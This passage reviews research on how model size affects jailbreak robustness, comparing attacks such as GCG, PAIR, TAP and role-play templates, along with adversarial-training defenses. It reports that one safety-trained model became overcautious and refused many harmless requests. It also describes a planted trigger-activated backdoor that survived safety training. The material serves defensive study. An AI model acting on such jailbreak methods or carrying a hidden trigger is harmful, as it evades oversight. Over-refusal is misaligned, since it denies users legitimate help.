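Neither explanation predicts that size will protect a model that has had no safety training. The results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers and SmolLM chat models fit this, and so do those for reward models, the preference models used in RLHF. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one developer, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as the researchers know, none of them had adversarial training, which is safety training on attack prompts generated against the model itself. Inserting a sentence into the text fooled the larger models more often, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

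For safety-trained models, the predictions depend on the attack. Suppose every size in a series has had equal safety training. If larger models learn better from that training, GCG should need more steps on them. If the size effect instead comes from unequal training, GCG should need about the same number of steps at every size.

If larger models learn more from safety training, they should be better at refusing jailbreak templates that differ from those they were trained on. But larger models also understand complicated templates better, which could outweigh this advantage even with equal safety training.

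Safety training on a fixed set of texts should help least against LLM-driven attacks, because the target has to refuse requests in wording it has never seen. If the size effect comes from unequal amounts of safety training, a small but heavily trained model can resist, as the early Llama models did. If it comes from larger models learning better from the same training, they should refuse requests in more of the new wordings.

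### Adversarial training at different sizes

The best evidence for better learning comes from a second set of experiments, in which Howe and colleagues adversarially trained their classifiers. In each round they ran GCG on 200 examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. They increased GCG from 8 steps at the start to 64 by the end, then tested the models with 128 steps.

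On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more computation in total, because each round takes more computation on a larger model.

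*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) quantified this by reanalyzing public data for eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale chose the analysis before looking at the results. On the Spam task, the computation needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10 percent grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, while the number of examples needed fell as N^−0.42. A model ten times as large would need about 4 times the computation but only about 38 percent as many examples. Because Pythia's pretraining computation grows in proportion to N, the defense's computation fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining computation at the smallest size to 0.03 percent at the largest.

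The exponent is uncertain because the training varied with model size. To use similar amounts of computation on every model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest 5, and GCG grew stronger more slowly in the longer runs. This probably inflated the computation figures for small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the estimate from them is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to resolve the uncertainty.

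Larger models may also have needed fewer rounds partly because they started out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at comparable rates during adversarial training. Where the larger models were more robust beforehand, they kept their advantage but did not extend it.

### Carrying protection to a changed attack

Whether larger models generalize better depended on how the attack changed. After training against GCG strings at the end of the prompt, the models faced several variations:

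- Against BEAST, a weaker token search, models of every size became more robust, and size gave no advantage.
- When GCG placed its string 90 percent of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
- When GCG placed its string at the start, no model was reliably protected. The team ran this test only once per model because it was expensive.

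Training on random strings, a weak attack, reversed the advantage, and small models gained more than larger ones. Small models' failure rate against GCG fell from above 95 percent to below 75. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned a simple rule, to treat strange endings as suspicious, that the larger ones had already learned. Canale found that random-string training did not bring GCG's success rate down to 10 percent at any model size, and the lowest rates were between 15 and 35 percent.

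All these variations are strings of tokens, so the experiments don't show whether a large model trained against GCG would do better than a small one against a role-play template or a persuasive attacker model.

### When attack and defense both grow

A defender can train for longer, but an attacker can also search for longer. To compare them, Howe and colleagues measured the computation A that GCG needs for a 2 percent success rate after the defender has spent computation D on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie roughly on a straight line for each model size:

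log A = s·log D + c

When the defender doubles its computation D, the attacker must multiply its computation A by 2ˢ to keep up, where s is the slope. If s were 1, the attacker would also have to double its computation. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every size they studied, so the attacker can keep up with less than twice the computation.

In this invented example, both models have a slope of 0.5. The larger model's line is higher because attacking it takes three times the resources after the same amount of adversarial training.

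| Defender's computation | Attacker's computation, small model | Attacker's computation, large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 64 | 8 | 24 |

Suppose both sides quadruple the resources they use on the small model, the defender from 4 to 16 units and the attacker from 2 to 8. The attacker now needs only 4 units for a 2 percent success rate, so 8 units will achieve a higher rate. The same happens on the large model, where the attacker goes from 6 to 24 units but needs only 12.

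Larger models did have higher lines in the real data. If the trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. But a higher line doesn't change the slope, so on a model of any fixed size the defender still falls behind as both sides use more computation. This defense would therefore depend on building ever larger models. The extrapolation is also based on classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. Against attacks that the models had not trained on, the slopes were even worse for the defender.

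A developer runs adversarial training once, while A is the compute used to attack a single input, which favors the defender. However, one string found by a long search may work on many requests, as Zou and colleagues showed with Llama 2.

### Protection against one attack and not another

HarmBench contains an example of uneven protection at a single model size. Mazeika and colleagues applied their adversarial-training method, R2D2, to Mistral 7B, using the code that Zephyr's developers had used to make Zephyr 7B from the same model. GCG took about 20 minutes to find one string, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and slightly improved a few of them at each training step. The training made a compliant opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and it included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

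The success rates below include HarmBench's copyright requests, so GCG's rate against Zephyr is lower than the 90.5 percent it reaches on standard requests alone.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Odds of success divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 39 |
| Templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 12 |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 1.5 |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 1.3 |

R2D2's protection carried over to templates, which its training didn't include, but barely to PAIR and TAP. Zephyr's developers had done nothing to make it refuse, so any refusal training might have helped against fixed texts. PAIR and TAP use an attacker model, which can abandon wording that fails. They also don't rely on forcing the response to begin in a particular way, the tactic R2D2 trains against. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

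Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, instead trained a defender model against an attacker model, with both learning throughout. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers, and a judge compares pairs of attempts and picks the better one. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look harmful, so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. The attacker gets no credit for changing what a request asks for. The team applied the method to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against the trained models.

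| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Odds divided by | Llama 3.1 8B | Odds divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | 45.0% → 7.2% | 10.5 | 42.5% → 9.1% | 7.4 |
| TAP | 48.8% → 10.0% | 8.6 | 49.0% → 12.8% | 6.5 |
| GCG | 61.6% → 25.3% | 4.7 | 42.8% → 24.4% | 2.3 |
| Role-play templates (separate test set) | 36.3% → 10.3% | 5.0 | 49.3% → 42.0% | 1.3 |

Robustness improved most against LLM-driven attacks, the reverse of R2D2's pattern. GCG also became less successful, even though Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained only on readable prompts. Training against an attacker that invents new prompts left the Llama model nearly as vulnerable as before to role-play templates that have been public for years.

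Some of the Llama model's robustness came from general caution. It answered 98.8 percent of a set of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks before training and 69.9 percent afterward. The Qwen model's rate fell only from 100 to 94.4 percent.

These experiments show that a difference in safety training can look like an effect of size. Zephyr 7B and its R2D2 counterpart have the same number of parameters, but if the R2D2 model had been the larger one in a series, a researcher would have concluded that size protects strongly against GCG and templates and hardly at all against PAIR and TAP. With the training used by Paulus and colleagues, size would have seemed to protect most against PAIR and TAP. So when a size effect appears for only one kind of attack, a plausible cause is the prompts the developer chose for training, which are rarely published.

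### Better refusals or better resistance to jailbreaks

If larger models have simply learned to refuse better, they should also outperform smaller models on direct requests. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested each of twelve models on 400 direct requests, then on the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Direct request | Inside a jailbreak | Odds multiplied by |
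| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6 |

Jailbreak prompts raised the odds of compliance by a broadly similar factor at every size. About 70 percent of the log-odds gap between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models was already present in their answers to direct requests. The factor looks somewhat lower for large models, but Pal calculates that this difference nearly disappears if the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies. A compliance rate of 1.8 percent on direct requests is only about seven replies, so a few judging errors can change it substantially.

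The Qwen2.5 trend is the opposite of what Mazeika and colleagues found for the first Qwen series, where templates worked best on the largest model. Alibaba may have trained the larger Qwen2.5 models more thoroughly, or the larger models may have learned more from the same data. But the two tests used different templates and judges, and Pal ran the small models locally with compressed weights while commercial hosts ran the large ones.

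Within Qwen2.5, the effect of size can also differ between token searches and templates. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that, between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the computation needed to break a model rose 20-fold with GCG but only 2.8-fold with a set of templates. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so if the figures count the computation of running the target, GCG needed only about 1.4 times as many steps on it, and the templates needed about a fifth as many attempts. That is weak evidence that Alibaba's training made the larger model better at resisting jailbreaks than the smaller one.

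### One recipe at several sizes

Few studies apply the same safety training to models of different sizes. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took requests that a model refused when asked directly but answered inside a jailbreak, and trained the model to give its own refusal in both cases. The jailbreaks included role-play, text added before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one among them. Some of the test jailbreaks were not used in training.

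| Model | ClearHarm requests | Odds divided by | WildguardTest requests | Odds divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 56 | 39.2% → 16.8% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 68 | 44.4% → 17.4% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 16 | 51.4% → 20.3% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 26 | 55.5% → 18.4% | 5.5 |

The larger model gained more robustness from the training in all four comparisons, which supports the idea that larger models learn better from it. However, there are only two pairs of models, and the difference is modest except on ClearHarm in Gemma 3. Before the training, the larger model was easier to jailbreak in three of the four comparisons. Afterward, the two Gemma 2 models were almost equally robust, as were the two Gemma 3 models on WildguardTest. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning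 rate for each model, and the number of training examples ranged from 830 to 1,330 depending on how readily the model refused.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on another model's responses, which was meant to prevent jailbreaks, made them easier to jailbreak. This happened to models with 12 to 14 billion parameters as well as to smaller ones. The Gemma models deteriorated most in both size groups, so the paper attributed the differences more to model series than to size.

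Canale applied the same recipe to seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to correct problems other than jailbreaks. Correcting false answers took about the same computation at every size, and therefore about a tenth as many examples for each tenfold increase in parameters. Correcting risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, took about three times the computation and a third as many examples for each tenfold increase. The result for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) was inconclusive.

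Canale also planted a hidden behavior that appeared only after a trigger phrase. Training on prompts containing the trigger removed the behavior within 256 examples. Safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of five model sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so better learning evidently can't make up for training data that omits the trigger.

### What a controlled experiment would hold fixed

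An experiment would have to take pretrained models of several sizes, none with safety training, and train them all the same way. "The same" could mean the same number of examples or the same amount of computation, and the choice could decide the result. If Canale's estimates for Pythia hold, a model ten times as large needs 38 percent as many examples to be equally robust. The larger model would therefore be more robust if both were trained on the same number of examples. With the same computation, it could train on only about a tenth as many examples as the smaller model, and would be less robust.

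Safety training at each size would also need a limit on how many harmless requests the model may refuse. Otherwise, if a recipe made only one size very cautious, as happened with Llama 3.1 8B, the result would look like a size effect.

Researchers could separate the effects of the different kinds of attack by training four copies of each model, one against GCG, one against an attacker model, one against both and one against neither, then running every attack on every copy. Canale proposes attacking each target twice, once with an attacker model that stays the same at all sizes and once with one that grows with the target. The difference between the two results would show how much of a size effect comes from the target outgrowing its attacker. Canale has run only reduced versions of this protocol.

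Measuring the effect of size would take more than one model per size, because models of the same size can refuse different jailbreaks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models that differed in their pretraining data or only in the random seed of the pretraining run. This produced 150 models, and they tested each one on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Refusals had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts for two models from the same pretraining run, compared with 0.811 for two models from separate runs on the same data.

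Only 27 percent of pairs of separate pretraining runs had the same most effective template out of the 91. The overall jailbreak success rate also varied between models. The pretraining data explained 49 percent of this variation, the particular pretraining run explained 32 percent, and the order of examples in later training explained the rest.

Developers normally release one pretraining run per size, so two sizes in a series can differ by chance in their robustness and in the template they are most vulnerable to. Chang and colleagues saw the same dependence on the run at 150 million and 300 million parameters. Three pretraining runs are available at each of their three sizes, so researchers could repeat a size comparison cheaply up to 1 billion parameters, but pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model three times would be far more expensive.
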